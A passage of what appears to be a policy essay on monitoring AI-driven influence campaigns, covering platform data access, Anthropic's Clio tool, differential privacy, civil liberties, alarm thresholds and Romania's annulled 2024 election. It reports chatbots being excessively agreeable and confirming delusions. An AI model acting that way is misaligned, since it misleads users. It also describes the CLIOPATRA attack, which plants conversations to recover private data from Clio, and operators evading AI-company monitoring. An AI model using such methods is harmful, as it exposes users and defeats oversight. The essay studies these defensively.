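| Economic anomalies | Orders, card payments, sales and fraud complaints | Exchanges, banks, shops and regulators |
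| Chatbot influence | Prompts and replies, or summaries of them | Each AI company, for its own service |

Except for survey respondents, who agree to take part, a monitor would count most people without asking them. Whether the loss of privacy is acceptable therefore depends heavily on who holds the data and in what form.

### Getting data from platforms

Until 2023, researchers could collect large samples of tweets for free through Twitter's API, an interface that lets software request data directly. The company, now called X, then began charging, and its "Pro" tier costs at least $5,000 a month (Marsh and Seiling, 2026, *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*). In August 2024, less than three months before the US presidential election, Meta closed CrowdTangle, a free tool that journalists and researchers had used to see which public posts were spreading on Facebook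 and Instagram. A British taskforce concluded in September 2026 that researchers still face significant barriers to accessing social media data (Gardener, 2026, *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*).

The European Union has tried to reverse this trend with Article 40 of its Digital Services Act. It applies to platforms and search engines that reach at least 45 million people a month in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The European Commission added ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox to the list of covered services in August 2026, as Peers notes in *Digital Services Act* (2026). Paragraph 12 lets researchers ask a platform for data that anyone can see on its site, in real time where technically possible. Paragraph 4 lets them ask a national regulator to approve them for internal data, such as who saw what. The Commission adopted the detailed rules for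 paragraph 4 requests in July 2025, and applications opened that October.

Access to public data has improved, mostly because of legal action against X. In December 2025 the Commission fined the company €120 million, partly because it had made public data too hard to obtain. *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026) reports that X had accepted only 4.7 per cent of requests. In February 2026 a Berlin court ordered X to give Democracy Reporting International, a research and advocacy group, access to public data until the end of June to study risks around the Hungarian election. The group had lost an earlier case about German elections because the court thought the group had waited too long to sue.

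On 15 July the Commission accepted X's promises to provide free API access, allow eligible researchers to collect public data with their own software, and process applications faster. Samuel (2026) points out in *X's Data Access Remedies* that the Commission disclosed few details. X had not given direct access to any researcher in a public tracker of applications.

Internal data are much harder to get. *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) reports that researchers had filed almost 50 requests by May 2026, but none had yet obtained access. *If at first you don't succeed* (DSA Observatory, 2026) describes the refusal of one team, two of whose members had taken part in an earlier pilot on how the procedure should work. The team applied for data from TikTok on 28 October 2025, the day the application portal opened. Nearly four months later, the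 Irish regulator replied that the application had failed on five of seven criteria, including proof of the applicants' status and their independence from commercial interests.

Outsiders in Europe may therefore soon be able to track posts and coordination, but not exposure. Article 40 is also poorly suited to a permanent monitor, because researchers must show that the data they want are necessary and proportionate for a particular study.

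The data that researchers do receive are incomplete. Stravato Emes (2026), in *Why Better Platform Data Won't Show Regulators What They Need to See*, cites studies showing that research APIs leave out about half of what users see on Instagram's Explore feed and a quarter of the videos on TikTok's For You feed. Between 17.7 and 23.3 per cent of posts become inaccessible within weeks, which can distort a baseline. If a fifth of last year's posts have disappeared, an analyst who downloads the rest today and compares them with this week's posts will see a 25 per cent rise even if people are posting at the same rate. Analysts can avoid this by counting posts at the same length of time after publication and saving the counts. But Meta and TikTok require researchers to delete posts that the platforms later remove, so researchers can lose the evidence of past campaigns they need to test a new detector.

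Volunteers can supply some of the data that platforms withhold. Europeans have a legal right to request their own data, which they can pass on to researchers, and some projects collect data directly from volunteers' browsers. This data can show what an algorithm recommended to particular people. However, the files TikTok provides often contain only a list of links, which stop working when a video disappears. Panels of volunteers are also small. If a campaign reached 0.5 per cent of the population, a representative panel of 2,000 donors would include about ten people who had seen it.

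### What AI companies can see

AI companies hold a different kind of evidence, because they receive the prompts. In 2024 Anthropic described a tool for studying conversations in bulk without having people read them. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, explain how it works:

1. A model answers a question about each conversation, such as what task the user wanted done, and leaves out private details.
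2. Software groups similar answers and discards any group with too few accounts or conversations.
3. A model writes a title and a short summary for each remaining group.
4. A model checks the summaries and removes any group whose summary reveals private information.

Running Clio on 100,000 conversations cost about $49. In a test on almost 20,000 invented conversations, it sorted topics into categories with 94 per cent accuracy.

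Anthropic drops some of these protections when it uses Clio to look for abuse. It keeps small groups, skips the final check and can link results to individual accounts, although only a few authorised staff may see them. Anthropic found a network of automated accounts this way. They were generating keywords for search-engine spam, even though no single conversation broke the rules. Anthropic also used Clio before the 2024 US elections, and most of the election-related activity it removed was ordinary campaigning, which its policies prohibit.

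The version with full privacy protection would have been much less useful for this work. For example, it would have discarded the Kenyan operator's batches of 50 tweets unless enough other people had made similar requests. Tamkin and colleagues also warn that Clio can't prove that a behaviour is absent.

In spring 2026 Anthropic let three outside research groups use the same tool, now called Anthropic Insights, to study about 250,000 conversations each. The researchers wrote the questions but saw only the resulting categories. A badly worded question can produce misleading categories, and Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that such errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the conversations. The studies excluded business customers and anyone using Claude through its API, which is how an operator would normally connect it to hundreds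 of accounts. Each study also used a single sample from a different short period, so the results can't serve as a continuing baseline.

OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) is closer to a time series. It covers messages from July 2024 to September 2026 and reports what people use ChatGPT for, by broad topic. But according to OpenAI's *Download data and methodology*, the data exclude messages from accounts that the company has banned. Banning a campaign's operators therefore removes their messages from the statistics, and a visible rise that the campaign had caused could disappear from later versions of the data.

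These methods are better suited to finding harmful influence by the chatbot itself. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. In 0.076 per cent of them, or about 1,140, the model showed what the paper calls severe potential to distort a user's sense of reality, for instance by confirming a delusion. The counts from two weekly samples of this size would typically differ by about 4 per cent by chance, so an alarm set at three standard deviations would detect a rise of about an eighth. With samples of 100,000 conversations, the count would have to rise by about half to trigger the alarm.

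Sharma and colleagues also found that moderate or severe cases became more common over the previous year among conversations that users submitted as feedback. They can't tell whether this was because the models changed or because different kinds of people sent feedback. Privacy rules limited them to single conversations, so they would have missed influence that built up over several. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports that Claude was excessively agreeable in 9 per cent of conversations in which people sought personal advice, and in 25 per cent of those about relationships, but that researchers could not tell from the transcripts whether Claude had changed anyone's mind.

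None of this covers an operator who downloads an open-weight model and runs it on their own computers, because no AI company receives the prompts. The agents in the Iranian, Chinese and Israeli campaigns reportedly ran on such models. An operator can also divide the work among several companies' chatbots so that each company sees only part of it. AI companies' data could still reveal an accidental political lean in a popular chatbot, but the most careful operators can avoid appearing in the data.

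### Differential privacy in numbers

Clio's privacy protections depend on models following instructions, and the protections can fail. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of the system using invented medical conversations. An attacker who could add conversations and knew the target's age, gender and one symptom recovered the target's medical history in up to 65 per cent of cases. The attack worked less often on larger datasets.

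Anthropic considers such an attack impractical against its real system, because the attacker would not know when to plant conversations and most of the planted conversations would never enter the sample. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) adds that specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the published data and failed. Annamalai and colleagues reply that privacy then depends on how hard it is to plant enough conversations. Both points seem right, since this attack would be difficult in practice but nobody can prove that future attacks will be difficult too.

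Differential privacy offers such a proof. It is a method that adds random noise to published statistics so that they reveal almost nothing about any one person. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, give the standard definition. Take two datasets, x and x′, that differ by one record, which can be everything about one person. A process M is differentially private if, for every set of possible results E,

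Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

Here δ is a tiny allowance, often zero, and ε measures how much privacy a person can lose. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, including one person's data can make any result at most about 10.5 per cent more likely.

Suppose a monitor publishes the number of people who posted about electricity prices each day. Adding or removing one person changes the count by at most one, so the usual method adds noise with a standard deviation of √2/ε. For ε = 0.1 that is about 14 people, which hardly matters in a large country. But someone may post every day, and the privacy losses add up. After a year of daily counts, simple addition gives a total ε of 36.5. One person's posts could then make a result e^36.5, or about seven million billion, times likelier, so the guarantee gives no meaningful protection.

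To hold the whole year to ε = 1, each day can use only 1/365 of that budget, and the noise rises to about 516 people a day:

| People in the community | Noise of 14, as a share | Noise of 516, as a share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.05% |
| 10,000 | 0.14% | 5% |
| 500 | 3% | 103% |

The stricter standard adds noise that barely affects statistics for a million people but makes them useless for a community of 500, because the noise is larger than the community itself. Small groups that an operator targets are therefore the hardest to monitor while protecting their privacy.

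Better methods reduce this problem but don't remove it. Simple addition gives the highest estimate of the total privacy loss. If analysts use normally distributed noise and allow a δ of one in a million, they need noise of only about 100 people a day. Publishing weekly counts instead of daily ones reduces the noise to about 74 people even with simple addition, but delays the alarm by up to a week.

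A platform could also withhold the counts and publish only whether one has crossed a threshold. The sparse vector technique can keep a year of daily checks within ε = 1, provided that monitoring stops at the first alarm. The platform would have to set the threshold about 35 people higher to keep the chance of a false alarm from the noise below 5 per cent for the year. In a community of 500, it could then detect 50 extra people posting on one day but probably not ten. Continuing to monitor after an alarm would require a new privacy budget. A person in 20 monitored communities would also use up 20 budgets, unless the platform divided one budget among the communities and added more noise to each.

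Noise added for privacy also slows detection. If it varies as much as the ordinary forecast errors, a shift of one standard deviation shrinks to 0.7 standard deviations, and the shortest achievable delay roughly doubles.

Liu and colleagues apply the same guarantee to summaries of chatbot conversations. Their system adds noise to the size of each group, skips groups that then appear too small, and has a model summarize the rest using only common keywords on a prepared list. The guarantee holds whatever the model does with the keywords. However, a new campaign's slogan would not appear in the summaries a monitor sees unless someone had updated the list.

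### Noise and errors in Facebook's data

The best-known test of differential privacy on social media data is a dataset that Facebook released to approved researchers in 2020. King and Persily report in *Unprecedented Facebook URLs Dataset now Available for Academic Research* that it covered 38 million links, each shared publicly more than 100 times between January 2017 and July 2019. It included exposure data, which researchers rarely get. Messing, whose team built the dataset, explains in *Facebook Condor URLs Data Release* (2020) that the figures were broken down by month, country, age and gender.

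*Statistically Valid Inferences from Differentially Private Data Releases* shows that, without correction, the noise can weaken or exaggerate relationships in the data, or even reverse their direction. For example, if the noise in one measure varies as much as the true values, a simple regression on that measure will find only half the real effect. Researchers can correct for this because Facebook disclosed how much noise it had added, but the corrected estimates are less precise. The threshold of 100 public shares also removed many of the obscure links that a small, targeted campaign would probably use.

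In September 2021 researchers learned that Facebook had accidentally left out half of its US users, those without a score for their political leaning, from data it shared with researchers. Bailey, Gregersen and Roesner had to add a warning to a paper they had already published. The omission was unrelated to privacy, and it was worse than noise because researchers can correct for noise when they know its size, but nobody outside the company could have corrected for missing people they didn't know about. An alarm based on changes over time would not have revealed the error either, if the same kind of user was missing every month.

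Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino discovered Facebook's mistake by comparing the dataset with another report the company had published. Alliancy's *DSA, EHDS* reports that a European Commission official recommended similar checks at a meeting in Paris in November 2026, saying that researchers should compare platforms' internal data with advertising registers, transparency reports and court documents.

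### The civil-liberties argument

Critics of monitoring argue that it discourages people from speaking, that aggregate data can be traced back to individuals, and that governments will use a tool built against foreign manipulation to target their critics at home. The evidence for each claim is different.

There is some evidence that people behave differently when they think the state is watching. In a 2016 paper in the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, Jonathon Penney found that views of terrorism-related Wikipedia articles fell after June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance by American intelligence agencies. Unlike those agencies, a monitor that keeps only counts could not identify individuals. But users can't check what a monitor keeps, so they might react similarly. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that some users might find even Clio invasive.

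Aggregates can be traced to individuals unless someone takes precautions. Anthropic's appendix gives an example. If a table shows that 70 per cent of a group of 100 conversations had low frustration and 29 per cent had medium, the remaining conversation must have had high frustration. Differential privacy limits what such deductions can reveal about any one person, but it adds the noise already described. It also doesn't protect groups, so a differentially private statistic could still show that members of one religious minority had begun to discuss emigrating. And the original records still exist, so a hacker might steal them or a court might order their release.

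A documented case supports the fear that governments will misuse monitoring. The British government set up its Counter Disinformation Unit in 2019 to combat foreign interference in European elections. During the Covid lockdowns, the unit also began monitoring posts by members of the British public, according to *UK minister defends government's rebranded Counter Disinformation Unit* (Attenborough, 2024), published by the Free Speech Union, a campaign group. According to the encyclopedia article *Counter disinformation unit*, the unit monitored prominent critics of the government's pandemic policies and commissioned reports from Logically, an AI company. It could also flag posts to platforms.

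The government replies that the unit analyses only publicly available information. In October 2023 it renamed the unit the National Security Online Information Team. A minister told Parliament that the new name better reflected a revised remit, which covers threats from foreign states, risks to elections, and the use of AI and deepfakes. Powerbase's *Counter Disinformation Unit* reports that he declined to disclose the team's funding because this would help hostile actors judge its capabilities. The Foreign Affairs Committee's *Correspondence with the Minister for AI and Online Safety* (2026) confirms that the team was still operating in January 2026.

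The reply about public information only partly answers the objection, because people usually criticise governments in public. The narrower remit is more reassuring, but the original purpose was also narrow and lasted only until an emergency. Powerbase's *National Security Online Information Team* cites a Telegraph report that the government brought in the renamed team to monitor social media during the riots of August 2024. This may have been within the remit, since foreign accounts can spread false stories during a riot, but it shows how hard it is to watch for foreign manipulation without also watching domestic unrest.

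Outside scrutiny may have reduced the number of posts the government flagged to platforms. Big Brother Watch's *Government’s secret counter-disinformation policies revealed* reports that the government flagged 95 per cent fewer posts after the group published an investigation. But the pandemic was also receding, so the number would probably have fallen anyway.

This case is strong evidence that a monitoring unit's targets can expand, but weaker evidence against population-level monitoring in particular, because the unit's staff and contractors could read what people wrote. A system that stored only noisy daily counts could not have produced a file on a critic, even if ministers had wanted one, though a system that stored which account shared what could easily have done so.

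### Would the safeguards work?

Schroeder and colleagues propose monitoring behaviour rather than the meaning of posts, which would make it harder to target a view directly. But detectors can still flag genuine protesters, and they flag some political communities far more often than others. Detecting coordination also requires more personal data than counting posts, because software has to compare what each account shared and when. Replacing account names with codes, as US regulators have done in the Consolidated Audit Trail, helps protect privacy, but the protection is weaker for social media because anyone can search for a public post and find its author.

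An independent custodian, such as a university or a data regulator, could hold these records and send the government only alarms, which would keep the data away from officials who might misuse it. France already has a secure centre through which approved researchers use confidential records, and the committee that oversees access handles about 750 requests a year, according to Alliancy. The custodian's independence would depend on who funds it and who makes its appointments, and it would still rely on platforms to supply complete data.

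A technical alternative is to prevent anyone from seeing the records. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (2025) describes a Google system that processes conversations inside secure hardware and releases only differentially private totals, so the company running the service never sees an individual conversation or any intermediate result. This is probably the best protection for a monitor that only has to raise alarms. To find out who was responsible, investigators would have to obtain the underlying posts some other way, such as by court order.

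An analyst needs several years of data to establish a baseline, but a rule might require deleting posts after 90 days. One compromise is to delete the posts and keep the counts. The counts are enough to track volume, although nobody could later apply an improved AI-text detector to the deleted posts. They are less useful for detecting coordination, because a campaign whose accounts act together once every few months would leave few matches within any 90-day period.

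Public audits would most directly address the misuse seen in Britain, but publishing every threshold would show operators how much they could post unnoticed. Auditors could check current thresholds confidentially and publish them a year later. They could report immediately how many alarms the system raised, how often officials asked who was behind an account, and how many of those accounts belonged to people in their own country. These numbers would be of little use to a foreign operator, and a sudden rise in the number of domestic accounts would be a warning that officials had begun using the system to watch the government's critics.

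## Acting on an alarm and the cost of a false one

Officials should rarely need to ask who is behind an account, because most alarms have duller explanations. Suppose the monitor counts 900 posts about electricity prices on a day when it forecast 520. A sensible team would work through five questions, starting with the cheapest:

1. **Is the number right?** The platform may have changed its interface or sent the same file twice. An engineer can usually find out within an hour.
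2. **Is there an ordinary cause?** Someone reads the news and a sample of the posts, looking for a price rise, a television documentary or an openly organised protest.
3. **Who is responsible?** The platform checks logins and payments, while outside investigators look for shared servers or copied text. This can take weeks.
4. **Does it matter?** The team estimates how many real people saw the posts and whether anyone outside the network repeated them.
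5. **Who needs to know?** It could be the platform, the person under attack, the election authority or the public.

Unlike the first two questions, the third requires private information about individuals, so the team should ask it only if the first two fail to explain the alarm. The order of the others can change. A network that nobody reads may need no public warning even if its operator is known. If a swarm is harassing a journalist, the team should contact her before finding the culprit, because she may leave public life if it waits.

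### When the evidence is strong enough

Let p be the probability that manipulation is taking place, C_F the cost of acting wrongly and C_M the cost of failing to act. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_F, and doing nothing has an expected cost of p × C_M. Acting is therefore the better choice when

p > C_F / (C_F + C_M)

If missing real manipulation is 20 times as bad as issuing a public warning over a false alarm, a warning is justified when the alarm has more than a 1 in 21 (4.8 per cent) chance of being right. An internal check takes little effort, so a miss might be 200 times as bad as an unnecessary check, which lowers the required chance to 0.5 per cent. Alarms from the simple threshold on daily counts are right 1 per cent of the time, so they justify an internal check but not a public warning.

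The same formula gives a scale of responses. The ratios here are only illustrative:

| Response | Cost of a miss relative to a mistake | Act if p is above |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Check the data and the news | 200 | 0.5% |
| Ask the platform, in confidence, to examine the accounts | 20 | 4.8% |
| Temporarily stop recommending the posts | 2 | 33% |
| Warn the public | 0.5 | 67% |
| Name the operator publicly | 0.1 | 91% |

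Each check also changes the probability. Suppose that every check passes 80 per cent of real campaigns and 5 per cent of false alarms. The simple threshold produced 498 alarms a year, of which five were correct:

| Stage | Real campaigns left | False alarms left | Share correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alarm | 5 | 493 | 1% |
| After one check | 4 | 25 | 14% |
| After two | 3.2 | 1.2 | 72% |
| After three | 2.6 | 0.1 | 98% |

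One check is enough to justify a confidential request to the platform, two to justify a public warning, and three to name someone. But the team would name the operators of only two or three of the year's ten campaigns. The calculation also assumes that the checks' errors are independent. A review of the posts and a test for coordination might both mistake a fan club that posts in unison for a manipulation campaign, so the real figures would be worse.

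The formula assumes that a response prevents all the harm. If a warning comes so late that responding would prevent only a tenth of it, C_M should be a tenth as large. A response with a ratio of 20 then has a ratio of 2, and the probability needed to justify it rises from 4.8 to 33 per cent. Officials therefore need stronger evidence to act on a late alarm, although with an election two days away they will probably feel that weaker evidence is enough.

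People will also disagree about how harmful a missed campaign is relative to a false alarm. A government is likely to think that missing a campaign against itself would be worse than missing one against its opponents. People with no stake in an election should therefore set the ratios between these harms before it takes place.

Schroeder and colleagues suggest a milder response than a public warning. Their optional "AI shields" would label posts that probably came from a swarm and let users hide them. A wrong label would do less harm because it would affect only what users of the shield see. But operators could abuse the system by falsely reporting their opponents. Schroeder and colleagues are more wary of AI agents that post counter-messages, which a government could use to suppress dissent. They would allow these agents only under independent oversight, with clear labels, and after someone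 has verified the manipulation.

### What false alarms cost

In April 2018, British officials named the Twitter account @Ian56789 as a Russian bot that had spread propaganda after the Salisbury poisoning. Its owner, a British man who posted a great deal, then appeared live on Sky News. His views may well have matched Russia's, but the officials were wrong to call the account a bot.

Hamilton 68 is a more instructive case because it worked with aggregates. The Alliance for Securing Democracy, an American research group, launched the public dashboard in 2017. It showed which hashtags were popular among about 600 Twitter accounts that the group linked to Russian influence, but the group did not publish the list of accounts. In January 2018 two senior Democrats cited the dashboard when they asked Twitter and Facebook to investigate Russian involvement in #ReleaseTheMemo, a Republican campaign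 to publish a congressional memo. Twitter's staff had worked out which accounts were on the list. According to internal emails that the journalist Matt Taibbi published in 2023, only 36 of 644 had been registered in Russia, and many belonged to ordinary Americans, Canadians and Britons.

The Alliance replied that it had never claimed all the accounts were Russian or automated, and that journalists had misdescribed its work. This is fair, but it doesn't make the dashboard much better, because a chart of "Russian-linked" activity encourages people to dismiss whatever is popular on it, and nobody outside Twitter could check the list. A monitor that publishes its alarms without the evidence would create the same problem. Schroeder and colleagues want companies to disclose promptly when they flag an account for coordination, and to have a process for handling false positives. That would at least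 let someone like the owner of @Ian56789 object.

False alarms also wear out the people who receive them, as the Delphi group found.

Even a correct alarm can help the operator. Schroeder and colleagues warn, without giving examples, that some operators may welcome exposure because it causes as much confusion as successful deception. On the eve of the 2018 US midterm elections, for example, people claiming to speak for Russia's Internet Research Agency boasted that their fake accounts would decide the result. Facebook found little to support the claim and later called the tactic "perception hacking". Leaked documents from the Social Design Agency, the Moscow firm behind Doppelganger, point to a second motive. Thomas Rid, who analysed them in Foreign Affairs in 2024, found that the firm used Western reports about its work to show its funders that it was succeeding. A public warning should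 therefore state how many real people a campaign reached, especially if it reached hardly any.

### Warnings can make people doubt the truth

Experiments fairly consistently find that general warnings reduce belief in true information as well as false. Katherine Clayton and colleagues reported in Political Behavior in 2020 that a general warning about misleading articles made people less likely to believe both false and true headlines. John Ternovski, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow tested warnings about deepfakes in two experiments, published in 2022. The warnings made people more likely to think that the videos they watched were fake, including the real ones, and did not help them spot manipulated videos.

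In a 2024 Nature Human Behaviour study of 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong, Emma Hoes and colleagues found a similar effect with more specific measures. Fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation all reduced belief in false claims, but also in accurate ones.

A warning about manipulation can make readers doubt real people, and how much this matters depends on how common manipulation is. In Cyabra's study of the 2026 midterms, posts by real users accounted for 99.8 per cent of views on X. If a warning made readers doubt one in ten of the posts they saw, regardless of who wrote them, they would wrongly doubt about 500 posts by real users for every fake account's post they rightly doubted.

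Better wording can help. Sacha Altay, Andrea De Angelis and Emma Hoes tested different tips on 3,919 Americans. Tips that encouraged scepticism reduced belief in false news, tips that encouraged trust in reliable news increased belief in true news, and a mixture did both. A warning about a campaign could have a similar effect if it identified the false video and listed reliable sources for results or polling-station times. These experiments measured reactions to headlines and videos in a survey, so they can't show how a country would react to an official announcement in the last week of an election.

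### Romania, December 2024

Romania went much further than a warning when its Constitutional Court annulled the whole presidential election on 6 December 2024. Călin Georgescu, a little-known far-right independent, had come first in the opening round on 24 November, and the court had confirmed the result on 2 December. On 4 December the president's office released intelligence documents describing a covert campaign for him on TikTok.

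VIGINUM's *Manipularea algoritmilor și instrumentalizarea influencerilor* (2025), by the French agency that tracks foreign digital interference, brings together the signals that Romanian authorities, researchers and journalists had cited:

- Polls gave Georgescu less than 1 per cent four weeks before the vote and 10.6 per cent three or four days before it. He won almost 23 per cent.
- The followers and views of his TikTok account tripled between 10 and 24 November.
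- Romanian intelligence counted nearly 25,000 TikTok accounts that became especially active for him in the last two weeks. Of these, 797 had existed since 2016 and posted very little until 11 November.
- More than 100 influencers, with over 8 million followers between them, took part in a paid campaign describing an ideal president without naming anyone. Coordinated accounts then filled the comments with Georgescu's name.
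- A Romanian supporter, Bogdan Peșchir, gave at least $381,000 to influencers who backed Georgescu, using TikTok's own gift system. Georgescu declared no campaign spending.

Several of these are aggregate measures, and a monitor would probably have raised an alarm before the vote. The alarm alone would have proved little, since any candidate who suddenly becomes popular gains followers. A comparison with other candidates would have been stronger evidence. Swissinfo's *What Romania’s election turmoil reveals about TikTok’s political influence* reports such a comparison by Expert Forum, a Romanian think tank, which found that the number of accounts backing Georgescu grew by more in a few weeks than the number backing all his rivals had in a year.

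#### What later inquiries found

The evidence of hidden money has grown stronger. Prosecutors charged Peșchir with 265 counts of voter bribery totalling $879,000, according to VSquare. They charged Georgescu with six offences in early 2025, but none concerned the TikTok campaign. Romania Insider's *Romania has solid proof of Russian involvement in presidential campaign, president says* reports that Nicușor Dan, who won the repeat election in May 2025, thought the campaign could have cost €20 million. Prosecutors had traced only about €1 million.

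The network of 25,000 accounts is more doubtful. *The Foreign Censorship Threat Part II* (2026), a report by the House Judiciary Committee's Republican staff, quotes TikTok's reply to the European Commission on 7 December 2024, in which the company said it had neither found nor received any evidence of such a network associated with Georgescu's campaign. TikTok later announced that it had acted against a network of 27,199 fake accounts aimed at Romania. But according to VIGINUM, TikTok said that these accounts mainly promoted the Alliance for the Union of Romanians (AUR), a nationalist party that ran its own candidate against him, and promoted Georgescu only "to a lesser extent".

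It is also unclear who paid for the influencers. The House committee's staff cite press reports from late December 2024 that Romania's tax authority had traced the funding to the National Liberal Party, which was then in government. The staff conclude that the alleged Russian campaign was really Romanian. That goes too far, because the payments were for the influencers' videos and don't explain the coordinated comments under them or Peșchir's gifts. In February 2025 VIGINUM still described the sponsor of the pro-Georgescu campaign as unknown.

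In September 2025, Romania's prosecutor general, Alex Florența, said that four companies with clear links to Russia had targeted Romanians during the campaign, using bots, trolls and AI-written messages (Romania Insider's *Romania’s cancelled 2024 presidential elections influenced by Russia, general prosecutor says* (2025)). His account supports the claim that Russia tried to influence the election, but not that it ran Georgescu's TikTok campaign. Dan promised a fuller report, but it was still unpublished in late November 2026, a year and a half later (Popescu's *VIDEO Nicușor Dan* (2026)).

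By then Dan was also stressing that Russian influence was not the legal reason for the annulment. In a statement quoted in *Руско влияние от поне 10 години* (2026), he explained that the court's reasoning does not mention Russia, and that whether a state was behind the campaign made no legal difference. He still regarded the election as an episode in Russia's hybrid war. Mediafax's *Presidential Administration responds to AUR report* lists the actual grounds as the opaque use of digital technologies, unlabelled political advertising and undeclared spending.

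#### For and against the annulment

The strongest argument for the court is that Georgescu declared no spending in a campaign that plainly cost somebody a lot of money. The Venice Commission's *Urgent Report on the Cancellation of Election Results by Constitutional Courts* (2025), by the Council of Europe's advisers on constitutional law, points out that campaign rules become ineffective if judges have no remedy for gross violations. Changing the outcome also did not require an enormous effect. Georgescu finished about 350,000 votes ahead of the third-placed candidate, so he would have missed the run-off if one in six of his voters had stayed at home. Finally, a wrongly annulled election can be rerun within months, while a president serves for five years.

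This last argument weakened in March 2025, when the authorities barred Georgescu from the repeat election, so his supporters could vote again but not for him.

The strongest argument against the court is that it acted before anyone had checked the evidence. Dan's own office concedes that the evidence was incomplete because there had been too little time to verify it thoroughly, although it maintains that later checks have supported the court's decision. The court also acted on its own initiative, four days after confirming the result. AUR argues in a report of more than 400 pages that the court had no legal power to do this. AUR has an obvious interest in the matter, but the Venice Commission also thinks that courts should annul elections on their own initiative only in exceptional, clearly regulated circumstances, and that they must not rely solely on classified intelligence. The Romanian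 documents were declassified, which partly addresses the concern about secrecy, but they were summaries that outsiders could not verify.

No one estimated the campaign's effect on the vote. The presidency considers the effect evident because Georgescu rose from 3 per cent in the polls to 23 per cent of the vote within two weeks. But a poll taken just before the vote put him at 10.6 per cent, so much of the jump may reflect poor polling or voters deciding late. Septimius Pârvu of Expert Forum believes many people voted against the governing parties.

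The Venice Commission did not judge the Romanian case, but its general test resembles the rule for acting on an alarm. Annulling an election must do less harm than accepting a flawed result. The Commission thinks requiring proof of an actual effect would be too demanding, but it wants "genuine and objective doubts" about the result. It lists Romania among the countries that appear to require an effect to be more likely than not. A 50 per cent threshold implies that wrongly annulling an election and wrongly accepting its result are equally harmful. The threshold also applies to the probability that violations changed the result, which is lower than the probability that they took place.

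The public evidence makes serious violations of the finance rules very likely, but it is not enough to judge whether they more likely than not changed the result. The court's decision is therefore easier to defend as enforcement of campaign law than as a response to proven manipulation. It would have been easier still if officials had taken less drastic steps first. They had almost two weeks between the sudden activity of 11 November and the vote. TikTok could have examined the accounts and the gifts, and the election authority could have asked how a candidate with no budget was so visible. On 20 November the Central Electoral Bureau did complain to TikTok about unlabelled material. TikTok said it had blocked the posts in Romania, but the intelligence services said people could still see them.

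The decision has done harm, even if it was right. Pârvu calls it a "nuclear decision" that spread distrust from politicians to elections themselves. VIGINUM names lost confidence in the vote as one of the main harms of the manipulation campaign, but it is hard to say how much of that loss the annulment caused. Many people still believe the court acted because of Russia, so the annulment looks less justified each time investigators fail to publish proof of Russian control, even though its legal basis was something else.

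### Who decides when to go public

Countries have given these decisions to very different bodies:

| Body | What it covers | When it goes public | Who controls it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VIGINUM, France | Foreign interference visible in public online content | At the authorities' discretion, with no published probability threshold | The prime minister's security secretariat, with an ethics committee |
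| Election incident panel, Canada | Foreign or domestic threats to a federal election | When its members agree that a free and fair election is at risk | Five senior civil servants |
| European Centre for Democratic Resilience, EU | Information shared between member states | No single threshold, since governments keep their own powers to warn | The European Commission, with voluntary participation by governments |
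| Foreign Malign Influence Center, US, until its dismantling | Foreign influence, including on elections | After intelligence agencies had assessed a case together | The director of national intelligence, whom the president appoints |

VIGINUM's legal definition of interference requires foreign involvement, plainly false or misleading claims, artificial and massive distribution, and a threat to the nation's fundamental interests. In its report on Romania, the agency traced technical links between several marketing companies but rightly declined to name a sponsor without enough evidence. The foreign requirement protects French citizens from political surveillance, but it also means the case would have been largely outside VIGINUM's remit if a French party had paid the influencers.

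Canada's panel has the clearest rule and the highest threshold for a public announcement. It made none during the 2019 and 2021 elections. In 2021 the Conservative MP Kenny Chiu lost his seat near Vancouver after false claims about him spread on the Chinese app WeChat. A public inquiry later found a reasonable possibility that these claims had affected the local result. The panel had not warned voters because a threat to one seat did not amount to a threat to the national election. In 2025 the government added regular press briefings by the officials who monitor threats. They disclosed a WeChat operation about Prime Minister Mark Carney even though it did not meet the panel's threshold. This is much closer to a graded response, because officials can now release information without declaring an emergency.

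In November 2025, the European Commission announced its centre and a European network of fact-checkers as part of a plan called the European Democracy Shield. The House committee's staff call both "censorship hubs" that will pressure platforms to remove conservative content. This is a prediction, since both bodies are new, and sharing information between governments is not censorship. But the concern is reasonable because the Commission can also fine platforms under the Digital Services Act, so a platform that receives an informal alert from it may remove lawful posts to be safe. The centre could reduce this risk by publishing, after a short delay, every alert it sends to a platform.

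The United States dismantled most of its system in 2025. The attorney general disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force in February, the State Department closed its office on foreign information manipulation in April, and the director of national intelligence announced plans in August to dismantle the Foreign Malign Influence Center. The government also halted much of the election-disinformation work at its cybersecurity agency. Officials justified the closures partly by accusing these units of helping to censor Americans. Before the closures, in October 2024, federal agencies had publicly attributed a fake video of destroyed ballots in Pennsylvania to Russia about a day after it appeared. Two years later, outside researchers were just as quick to attribute Storm-1516's attack on a Senate candidate, so the public still received warnings. But unlike federal agencies, researchers can't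 demand payment records or obtain intercepted messages.

### An international observatory

Schroeder and colleagues propose an AI Influence Observatory, which would have had United Nations backing in the first version of their paper, from 2025. It would collect anonymised signs of coordination from platforms and AI companies, combine them with reports from civil society, and quickly publish advisories that rank each incident by the Observatory's confidence about its origin and by the civic harm it might do. Ranking incidents on both would help with graded responses, because the incidents with the most certain origins aren't necessarily the most harmful. The Observatory would also keep a public database of verified incidents. Schroeder and colleagues envisaged a governing board of rotating delegates from member states, engineers, independent technologists and civil-society watchdogs.

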